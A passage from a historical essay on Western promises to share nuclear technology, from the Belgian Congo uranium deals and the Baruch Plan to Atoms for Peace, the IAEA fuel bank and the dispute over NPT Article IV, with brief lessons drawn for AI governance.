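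Belgium replied on June 1, in the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium*, that production costs were a fair basis only for materials that were plentiful or easy to replace. The Congo's deposits might well run out by the end of the current contracts. The Belgians cited, without vouching for it, Union Minière's calculation that the buyers were paying $2 to $2.50 a pound more for ore from Colorado. They also asked for a higher surtax on uranium. In 1944 the parties had put off the question of taxing it because a tax would have drawn attention to the ore.

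At a meeting on June 11, Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, said that Congress would provide the money more readily if he could present the tax as a *fait accompli*. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of Anglo-American-Belgian Representatives at the Department of State* (1951) show that Arneson worried instead about whether the commission could justify a payment made for the Congo's sake rather than on the basis of 9(a).

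The commission approved a settlement on July 12. A memorandum of understanding would give the Congo more revenue from uranium and Belgium technical help from both governments. The minutes, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 578* (1951), omit the surtax rate and the total, so they do not show how far the two governments went beyond $8 million. Whatever the amount, Belgium received part of what it had been promised while its partners still described the promise as not yet due.

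### The agreements of 1955

Congress removed the main legal obstacle in 1954, when it rewrote the atomic energy law after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal. On June 15, 1955, the United States signed an agreement with Belgium on civil uses of atomic energy. Its preamble, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1956), publicly stated the substance of Article 9 of the secret 1944 agreement.

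Belgium gained a good deal from the agreement. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to supply the technical information needed to build specific power reactors in Belgium and its African territories, including classified information under certain conditions. Belgian engineers with security clearance could work on the reactor then under construction at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The commission would also sell Belgium uranium enriched to at most 20 percent, a limit meant to keep it well below weapons grade. In return, Belgium would try to secure for the Anglo-American buying agency a first option on 90 percent of its ore in 1956 and 1957, and on 75 percent from 1958 to 1960.

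Britain followed on November 18 with similar terms and access to its two reactors at Calder Hall. Spaak, who was foreign minister again, signed for Belgium. The UK government's *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955) was public from the start, but three weeks later a British minister told the Commons that it was not in the national interest to disclose the financial arrangements for the ore (Hansard (1955)).

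Both agreements replaced "equitable terms" with a promise to treat Belgium as well as other major uranium suppliers. The American promise excluded Canada from the comparison. The British one excluded the whole Commonwealth, which left it with little value because Canada, South Africa and Australia were all members. Belgium could also buy uranium back if the Congo's output collapsed and the Americans and British had either demilitarised their stockpiles or covered their civilian needs. But it could buy back only as much as it sold during the new agreements, so the wartime ore did not count.

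Belgium's first reactor, the research reactor BR1, started up at Mol in 1956. *BR1*, a page by the Belgian nuclear research centre SCK CEN, mentions a design from 1953, so the help given after 1951 probably mattered more to this reactor than the new agreements did. Those agreements are more closely connected to BR3, also at Mol. The United States had specifically agreed to give Belgium the information to build a pressurised-water reactor, the type at Shippingport. BR3 was an 11-megawatt reactor of that type, imported from the United States (World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Belgium*). Construction began in November 1957, and the reactor first supplied the grid on October 10, 1962 (World Nuclear Association's *BR 3*). SCK CEN's *BR3* describes it as the first of its kind in Europe and the prototype for Belgium's later power stations at Doel and Tihange.

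In 9(a), the Americans and British offered Belgium participation in what they did with the Congo's ore, but the 1955 agreements gave it no part in their power stations and instead let it buy fuel and information for its own. One could still say that they kept their word eighteen years late, since Belgium did get atomic power and American technology was central to it. But other countries were soon getting much the same terms without having supplied any uranium. Later American agreements with Switzerland and the Netherlands, for example, allowed each of them up to 6 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for testing materials, while Belgium was allowed 8 as a mark of its preferred position.

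The two governments seem to have replaced the promise with a smaller one, which they kept. In return for its ore, Belgium got some cash, an early place in the queue and access to Shippingport and Calder Hall. It did better than Britain did in the first decade of the Hyde Park memorandum, most likely because it kept selling ore. The ore sales do not explain the timing, however, because Belgium had ore to sell throughout, while substantial help with power reactors came only after Congress had changed the law and the United States had decided to share civilian technology widely.

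### What reached the Congo

Belgium ruled the Congo as a colony and made the deal for its uranium without asking the Congolese. No Congolese took part in the June 1951 meeting, where the three governments discussed the Congo's interests at length. Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the colony, spoke for the Congo while also serving as Belgium's high commissioner for atomic energy.

Ryckmans argued that uranium was the Congo's asset, that the deposit would run out, and that the colony's government would have to account to the Congolese people for how it had used the uranium. He said the colony spent all its existing uranium tax revenue in the Congo. He also thought it could properly give some of the new revenue to atomic research in Belgium, because the research would make uranium more valuable. The British delegate, Christopher Steel, did not see how this helped the Congo. He said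 that by the same reasoning, American and British research benefited the Congo too.

In their memorandum of June 1, the Belgians had warned that ignoring the Congo in the settlement would invite charges of "economic imperialism". They also insisted that any public announcement present the extra revenue as a gain for the Congo, on the understanding that part of it would pay for the atomic programme in Belgium. The Belgians were clearly concerned about appearances, but the Congo's treasury did stand to gain something, and they pushed for a higher tax than the buyers wanted to pay.

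The 1955 agreements also covered power reactors in the Congo, but nobody built one there. The colony did get a small American research reactor, TRICO, at Lovanium University in Léopoldville, now Kinshasa. Belgium bought the enriched uranium for it from the United States in December 1958 and still owned the fuel when the Congo became independent in 1960. On June 27, 1962, Belgium agreed to give the fuel to the new state for free, through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for the transfer of title to enriched uranium* (1963) lists 55 fuel elements and one incomplete element, containing about 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. By the conversion formula in the 1955 agreements, that fuel would have required about 640 kilograms of uranium in ore, roughly 0.05 percent of the amount in the 1944 contract.

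## The Baruch Plan: an offer to give up the atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1948

Britain and Belgium had promises dating from before the bomb worked, but the rest of the world, including the Soviet Union, received an offer only afterwards. In 1946 the United States proposed to hand its atomic plants, its knowledge and eventually its bombs to an international authority. Because of this timing, the offer was not a distribution promise, and it doesn't show whether governments keep promises they made beforehand. It does show what a government was willing to offer once it had a monopoly, and on what terms.

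### The declaration of November 1945

On November 15, 1945, Truman read reporters a declaration that he, Attlee and Mackenzie King had signed. According to the transcript published by the Truman Library (1945), the three leaders conceded that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that would do the same. They held back detailed industrial knowledge, because bombs and atomic power depended largely on the same methods, but said they would share it with other UN members as soon as "effective enforceable safeguards" against destructive use could be devised.

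The three leaders did not name anyone to decide when the safeguards were good enough. Nine months later, Congress reserved that decision for itself in the McMahon Act, which used almost the same words. According to Brown, the leaders already knew about the Soviet spy network in Canada that became public in February, so espionage alone did not stop them from making the offer.

In December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up on January 24, 1946. The Commission was to work in stages, as the declaration had suggested, so that the success of each stage would create enough confidence to begin the next.

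### An authority that would own the mines

The Americans now needed a plan to put to the Commission. Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired a committee that recruited five consultants, with Lilienthal as their chairman. The best known was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed something much more ambitious than inspection.

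If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was secretly serving a weapons programme. The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the mines, the stockpiles and every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation in itself, and other countries could take it as a warning. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if a country seized the ones on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs.

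Countries could still run reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed was hard to turn into bombs. But other scientists soon called denaturing impractical, and it has never worked as hoped, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a working paper that looks to the period for lessons about AI.

The Authority would need American knowledge. Acheson's committee sketched four points at which the United States might release it:

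1. While the UN and national legislatures debated the plan, it would release enough information for them to judge whether the plan could work.
2. When governments set up the Authority, it would release most of the remaining science.
3. When the Authority was ready for industrial production, it would release the technical know-how.
4. When the Authority took over research on explosives, it would release the design of the bomb.

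The committee estimated that the first release might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to arm itself. It set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The consultants pointed out that American bombs and plants would stay on American soil during the transition. If the plan broke down, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

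They argued that the United States should give up its monopoly because it would not last. They expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever the country did, so the plan would only speed up the loss. A country that believes this gives up much less by sharing than one that expects to stay ahead.

General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sat on Acheson's committee and signed its letter recommending the report, but he usually estimated that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Groves was confident partly because he thought the Americans and British could corner the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust, the agency that bought the Congo's ore. In December 1945 he claimed that the Trust controlled 97 percent of world output. The buying programme was secret, so people who doubted his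 forecast could not check this reasoning. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their proposal before addressing the Commission on June 14, 1946.

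The largest change was Baruch's call for "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", according to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block action against a violator, including itself. Baruch listed offences ranging from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work, and asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for a long debate.

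Baruch also left more room for private business. The consultants had wanted the Authority to own all the mines, but Baruch spoke of bringing uranium under its "dominion" and said the form of control would depend on the deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as moving mining and refining to private industry, which goes somewhat further than his speech.

The consultants had left the timing to negotiation, but Baruch set conditions for it. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full know-how once a control system was in "effective operation" and punishments for violations were in place. He added that the offer was subject to American "constitutional processes", so the Senate could still refuse to ratify the treaty.

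Zaidi and Dafoe describe the result as a "hidden U.S. veto". The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, and the United States could withdraw after learning how much the Soviet Union had, without having given up anything important. Their description is fair, but the consultants had also put raw materials first and kept American bombs in American hands during the transition, so Baruch was making explicit an advantage already in their plan.

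The Americans did not know how much they were offering to give up. In January 1946 military planners assumed they had 196 bombs, but the country had about seven. Truman had no clear idea of the number either, and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.

### Ban first or inspect first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on June 19 with a draft convention, which the Australian delegation to the United Nations summarised in a cable home. The signatories would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy all stocks within three months. One committee would then arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods, and another would consider how to prevent misuse. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it alone would have to disarm. It would also be the main supplier of information.

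| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Control of raw materials | Treaty with agreed punishments, then control of raw materials | Ban on making and using bombs |
| American bombs | Given up at a date to be negotiated | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
| Plants able to make bomb material | Owned by the Authority | Managed or owned by the Authority | Left to each country |
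| Veto over punishment | Not addressed | Removed | Kept |

Whichever side went first would be exposed for a time. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. If the Americans then found a reason to stop, they would have kept their weapons and learned where to find Soviet mines and plants to target. The worry was reasonable, since several American generals argued for a preventive attack in the next few years.

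Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no inspectors in place to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. They would still have known how to build more, but they were demobilising fast and, as OSTI's *International Control* explains, they relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe.

Although the United States made the offer after its project had succeeded, the offer had a time inconsistency problem of its own. Whichever side moved first would have to trust the other to do its part later, and the Soviet contribution would have been information, which no one can take back. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw this in the summer of 1946. He compared the Soviet Union to a player with only two cards, its uranium deposits and its scientific progress. He wrote that the Americans were asking to see both, after which "we will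 decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

The usual remedy is to trade in small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. The declaration had called for stages for this reason, but some of the steps were hard to make small. A government could not disclose the location of a secret plant gradually, and inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for its bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied one side without threatening the other.

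The two delegations instead spent much of their time on the veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wrong to insist on removing it. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and the other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he could hardly give way. The Soviet Union had a practical reason to keep the veto, since the United States and its allies had a majority in the UN. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

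On July 31 Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. Skobeltsyn thought this was a mistake, and in October he warned his superiors that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still condemned Baruch's plan before the General Assembly on October 29 as a device for preserving the American monopoly. On November 7, however, he cabled Stalin to ask for approval of a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The cables, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position could change. But the inspection bodies would have worked within the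 Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The vote and the collapse

In December Baruch submitted his conclusions for the Commission's first report. He argued that a ban on atomic weapons would be ineffective by itself and had to be part of a treaty creating a complete system of control. Gromyko relayed this text to Moscow in a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946). On December 30 the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), covering the vote for the New York Herald Tribune, reported that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto and would probably oppose the report in the Security Council.

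This vote took place in the Commission, though Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place it in the Council. The two abstentions could not stop the report, but the Soviet Union could block any action on it in the Council, and the plan was never adopted.

OSTI considers the plan to have failed by early 1947. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. In August the diplomat George Kennan called the talks worthless, and the Americans went back to bargaining with Britain over uranium. The Commission continued its work, and its third report was on the agenda of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) on June 22, 1948.

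### Did the Americans mean it?

The consultants almost certainly made their offer sincerely. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that they thought their plan was workable and the most realistic one available. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) describes even Baruch's version as revolutionary, which is reasonable because it would have left no country with atomic weapons. Baruch's insistence on safeguards does not prove bad faith, since any government in that position would have wanted them.

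Some historians are much harsher about Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* for the view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They favour a milder explanation, that Baruch offered as much as he thought the country could safely give and preferred no agreement to giving more. On the evidence they present, this seems more likely to me, because it explains his refusal to bargain without assuming that he meant the plan as propaganda. But the administration as a whole had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

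A third group of historians thinks that American intentions hardly mattered, because Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his proposal, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, according to the Wilson Center, Gromyko was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned it. Gromyko was a diplomat with little say in the policy, but his recollection is consistent with the timing of Stalin's order. It is weaker evidence of how a Soviet government without Stalin would have responded. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

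These readings are compatible. The consultants could have been sincere and Baruch grudging while Stalin was determined to have a bomb regardless. But because Stalin refused, the United States never had to decide whether to hand over its weapons. The conduct of Congress is the best clue to what the country would have done. Congress passed the McMahon Act while the Commission was still sitting, and senators who would not share industrial information with Britain would probably have been reluctant to ratify a treaty to hand over the country's atomic weapons.

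### What writers on AI have taken from it

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the Baruch Plan because influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up, which is rare. They conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. Stalin's bomb programme supports this conclusion, though Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have studied the Soviet side much less.

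Their finding that radical proposals can win official support is hard to dispute, since the American government adopted one. But that support was easy to give, because Baruch's version required little of the United States until the end. They also have good evidence that secrecy led to bad decisions, including the planners' 196 bombs and Groves's unexamined forecast. By their own reasoning, though, secrecy did not cause the plan's failure. Their suggestion that reformers look for officials who are about to leave office is little more than a guess, since it rests mainly on two men, Byrnes and the wartime secretary of war, Henry Stimson.

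They caution that the comparison with AI is limited because private companies do most of the work on AI, its development is harder to verify, and governments may have to act before there is any demonstration as clear as Hiroshima. They also warn that the episode is only one case.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts and examples of approaches that fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work is in the review, have revived the consultants' idea of international control. The history shows that governments can take such an idea seriously, but it provides no evidence that the idea works, because nobody ever set up the Authority.

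Boudreaux and colleagues give the most specific warning in the review. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Molotov's speech supports their account of the Soviet Union's public objection, but a fairer plan might still have failed because Stalin was already building a bomb. The plan also would not have locked in an American lead permanently, since the Authority would eventually have taken over the plants and stockpiles. The Soviet Union would have been exposed until then, however, so an AI agreement that promised equal shares at the end could meet the same objection.

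## Atoms for Peace and the treaty promise of peaceful nuclear technology

The American monopoly that the Baruch Plan dealt with was gone by the end of 1953. Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had also set off a thermonuclear device. That December, in his address to the UN General Assembly, *Atoms for Peace* (1953), President Eisenhower conceded that nuclear knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". He proposed that the countries that already had it start sharing its peaceful uses.

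### What Eisenhower offered

Eisenhower wanted the governments "principally involved" to give some of their uranium and fissile material, the kind that can fuel a bomb or a reactor, to a new international agency. The agency would guard this pool and allocate it to peaceful projects. He particularly wanted the agency to bring plentiful electricity to what he called the "power-starved areas of the world". Because much of the pool would come from military stocks, the plan would also "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles".

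Eisenhower gave no amounts or dates. Governments would contribute only "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence", the early contributions would be small, and Congress would have to approve any plan. These conditions made the promise easy to back out of, but they were not unusual for a speech meant to open a negotiation.

The United States offered the nuclear material after its bomb project had succeeded, as it had under Baruch. It offered the electricity before anyone knew whether atomic power would pay, so the offer of electricity was a full distribution promise. Eisenhower told the Assembly that the capability was "already proved", but American reactors had generated only token amounts of electricity, such as enough to light four bulbs at an experimental reactor in Idaho in December 1951.

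The drawdown would have suited the United States. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the country could give up two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position. This doesn't show that he was insincere, since a country is more likely to keep a promise that requires little sacrifice. But Soviet planners could also work out that the drawdown would favor the United States.

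### The pool and the drawdown

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in Vienna in 1957. David Fischer, a diplomat, helped negotiate its statute and then worked there for more than two decades. In *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, he wrote that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for it, none of which seemed likely to be carried out soon when it opened.

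The statute allowed the agency to set up stores of fissile material and recruit guards for them. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. People had expected nuclear material to be scarce, but by 1957 there was a glut. Fischer thought the agency would have had few customers even if it had built the stores.

Countries that wanted uranium or a reactor usually went straight to a supplier. The United States signed its first agreement of this kind with Turkey in June 1955, another with Belgium the same month, and dozens more within a few years. It also offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. Neither side had much reason to involve an international agency, because dealing directly let the Americans choose their customers and set their own conditions, and the customers got money along with the equipment.

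The drawdown did not happen. According to declassified US government figures, the American stockpile grew from 1,169 warheads in 1953 to 18,638 in 1960, Eisenhower's last full year as president, and peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Something like his idea was carried out forty years after the speech. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it as reactor fuel to the United States, which used it in its power stations.

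### Power for the "power-starved areas"

In 1970 India was the only developing country with a nuclear power station. Its two American-built reactors at Tarapur had begun commercial operation the year before. Today India has about two dozen reactors, mostly of its own design, and Pakistan has six that China supplied. China, which was very poor in 1953, has about sixty. Africa's only nuclear power station is in South Africa, and no country that the World Bank now classes as low-income has a commercial power reactor.

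Most of this shortfall came from the economics and size of nuclear plants rather than from suppliers holding back. As Fischer notes, competitive nuclear power was much further away in 1957 than Eisenhower had imagined, and when it arrived, the plants were large and expensive. Engineers generally avoid putting a single unit on a grid if it would supply more than about a tenth of the total, because a sudden shutdown could black out the country. Many poor countries had grids far too small for the reactors on sale. Since the technology did not become practical for these countries, their failure to benefit is little evidence of whether the United States would have kept its promise.

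Fischer explains in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the agency's aid to developing countries seldom involved nuclear power. Far more often, it supported small projects that used radioisotopes and radiation. Eisenhower had also mentioned agriculture and medicine, so the agency kept this part of the promise fairly well, though it was the cheapest part and the least useful to anyone who wanted a bomb.

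### What the suppliers shared most freely

Eisenhower had only hinted at sharing information, but suppliers released a great deal of it. At a UN conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, held in Geneva in August 1955, delegates from 73 countries presented about a thousand papers. The Americans flew in a working research reactor and afterwards sold it to Switzerland. French scientists published the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Fischer slightly overstates the openness in writing that by the end of the conference "almost all secrets of nuclear technology had been laid bare", because the main methods of enriching uranium stayed classified. Still, the conference broke sharply with the secrecy of the McMahon Act.

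Competition probably explains much of this openness. Once several countries had reactor programmes, each lost little by publishing what the others already knew and stood to gain prestige and customers.

Together, the United States and the Soviet Union also supplied research reactors to about forty countries. The early American exports ran on uranium enriched to at most 20 percent, but in the 1960s both suppliers began to send fuel enriched to around 90 percent, which is weapons-grade, because it made the reactors perform better. They did not keep close track of it. The U.S. Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that in 1993 American agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium abroad. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from French and Soviet research reactor fuel, and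 the Gulf War stopped it.

### A fuel bank, 66 years later

The agency finally acquired its own stock of low-enriched uranium in October 2019, when the first shipment arrived at a storage site in Kazakhstan. Rauf (2015) traced the idea of such a stock directly to Eisenhower's speech.

The modern version began in 2003, when the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a new approach to enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield material for a bomb. Governments and others made about a dozen proposals over the next four years. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for the bank if the agency could raise another $100 million. By May 2009 the United States, the European Union, Norway, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had provided or pledged the other $100 million, and the agency's board approved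 the bank in December 2010. Negotiating the agreement with Kazakhstan took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf blamed on inexperience on both sides and on the agency's demands.

The bank is much smaller than the pool of 1953 and has a different purpose. It holds about 90 tonnes of uranium, enough to refuel three large reactors, while the commercial market supplies more than 380 such reloads a year. A country can draw on it only if:

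- something has disrupted its fuel supply, and it cannot buy fuel on the market or from another government;
- it has accepted agency safeguards on all its nuclear material and is complying with them;
- it pays the full cost of replacing what it takes.

Rauf judged the conditions stricter than any national export controls. Some supplier countries had also wanted a veto over where the agency sent uranium they supplied, but the agency resisted. A veto would have defeated the purpose of an independent source.

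The bank helps countries that already have power reactors and reassures them that they do not need enrichment plants. It does nothing for a country that cannot afford a reactor. It is fair to call it a late version of the international reserve Eisenhower proposed, but it does not serve the purpose he intended.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons made the promise of peaceful technology part of international law. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the agency. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers committed to pursuing disarmament, and Article IV dealt with peaceful uses. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

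Article IV has two parts, which diplomats often run together. It recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with the treaty's ban on spreading or acquiring weapons. It also commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. The right means that others should not interfere, and the commitment means that they should help, but the words "fullest possible" leave each supplier to judge how much help is possible.

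The non-nuclear countries had the most leverage before they signed. They kept some afterwards because the treaty's members would have to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Any party can still withdraw at three months' notice, but threatening to do so would be a drastic response to a refused export licence.

Article V contained a promise about peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours and to free natural gas from rock. Non-nuclear countries worried that they would miss out by giving up nuclear explosives. The nuclear powers therefore promised to make the benefits available to them without discrimination, at a charge that would be "as low as possible" and exclude the cost of research. The supplier would have kept custody of the device, so the customer would have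 received the benefits of the explosion but learned nothing about the device's design.

No country ever received such an explosion under Article V. The United States carried out 27 tests for its peaceful explosions programme between 1961 and 1973 but found no commercial use for the explosions. The gas they released underground was radioactive, and customers did not want it. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 peaceful explosions before stopping in 1988, some of them to put out fires at gas wells. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed to interpret Article V in the light of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which left the article with almost no effect. It was still on the agenda in 2026, in the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Since the technology never proved useful, nobody can tell whether the nuclear powers would have kept the promise.

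### How India's test narrowed the promise

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was awkward for the countries that had written Article V. India had never joined the treaty, so the treaty did not forbid the test. But the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and ran on American heavy water. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither had secured a right to inspect the reactor. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that Canada would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful.

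Since 1971, some exporting countries had been drawing up a list of equipment they would sell only under inspection, and they published it that September. The test led them to go further, and in 1975 seven governments, including the Soviet one, began meeting privately in London. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its guidelines, published in 1978, called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to anyone. No developing country took part in the first meetings.

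Treaty members were affected too. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, and early the next year France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant there under American pressure. The United States had good reason for concern, because South Korea had been secretly exploring how to build a bomb. But Article IV had no provision letting suppliers withhold a whole class of technology from a member under inspection because they distrusted that member.

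Congress went further in 1978 and barred nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that did not place all their nuclear facilities under inspection. The law conflicted with a 1963 agreement in which the United States had promised to supply all the fuel for Tarapur for thirty years and India had promised to buy from no one else. India refused the wider inspections. President Jimmy Carter pushed through one more shipment in 1980, and France took over the supply in 1982. As in 1946, Congress had overridden a promise by the executive, although this time India had done much to provoke it.

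In 1992 the suppliers as a group adopted the same rule about inspecting all facilities. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India, which could then import power reactors while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. Countries that had signed the treaty in 1968 and never tested a nuclear device still faced restrictions on enrichment. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppliers tightened their terms purely to protect the bargain. India had become a large market and a useful counterweight to China.

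### Did sharing reactors spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that had received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme, or to obtain a bomb, in a given year. The link with starting a programme was stronger for countries facing military threats. Fuhrmann suggests that civilian help trains people and builds laboratories, which makes a bomb look more achievable when a threat appears.

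A country that already wants a bomb may also seek civilian help as a cover, which would produce the same pattern even if the help had no effect. Controlling for security threats addresses part of this problem, but a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle through International Atomic Energy Agency projects since 1972 were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), studied only help with weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or the plants that make it. He found that countries receiving such help were significantly more likely to acquire a bomb.

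In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) found, more reassuringly, that countries running or building power reactors were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that such programmes add technical capacity but also attract the attention of intelligence agencies and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, since its suppliers can cut it off.

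These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, including training and research, while Miller counted power programmes. Together, they suggest that expertise and fuel-cycle technology carry more risk than a power station that burns imported fuel. If so, the suppliers restricted roughly the right things after 1974. But only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so reclassifying one or two cases can change the estimates considerably.

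Critics of Atoms for Peace give more weight to particular countries. Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide who helped write the 1978 law, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2003 that the programme had accelerated proliferation. India is the best example, since it sent more than a thousand scientists and engineers to train in the United States before its nuclear test. Defenders compare the outcome with what people feared in the 1960s. NTI, which started the fuel bank, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Inspections probably deserve some of this credit, as do American alliances, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb.

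The inspection system also took time to build. According to Fischer, the agency had no safeguards when it opened and nothing to apply them to. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. For several years, suppliers therefore exported reactors under their own checks or none, and India's Canadian reactor dates from this period.

Historians have been more interested in motive. In *The Wretched Atom* (2021), Jacob Darwin Hamblin argues that American governments used the promise of abundance from nuclear technology as a Cold War tool in poorer countries. John Krige, in a 2006 article on Atoms for Peace and scientific intelligence, showed that American officials valued the Geneva conference partly as a way to find out what Soviet scientists knew. Both are persuasive about motive, but a government can still keep part of a promise it made out of self-interest. Self-interest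 may even explain which parts of this promise the United States kept. Sharing reactors and isotopes won it friends and customers, while giving up weapons material to an agency it did not control would have gained it very little.

### The dispute over Article IV in 2026

The latest conference to review the treaty met in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026. Delegates argued hardest about Iran. The United States had supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967, along with weapons-grade fuel. Iran had since learned to enrich uranium itself, to 60 percent, and the United States and Israel had bombed its nuclear sites.

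In the committee on peaceful uses, Britain denied that the treaty confers "a standalone right to uranium enrichment or spent fuel reprocessing", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026). It argued that the right in Article IV depends on complying with the ban on weapons. Iran answered that the right is unconditional and that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment.

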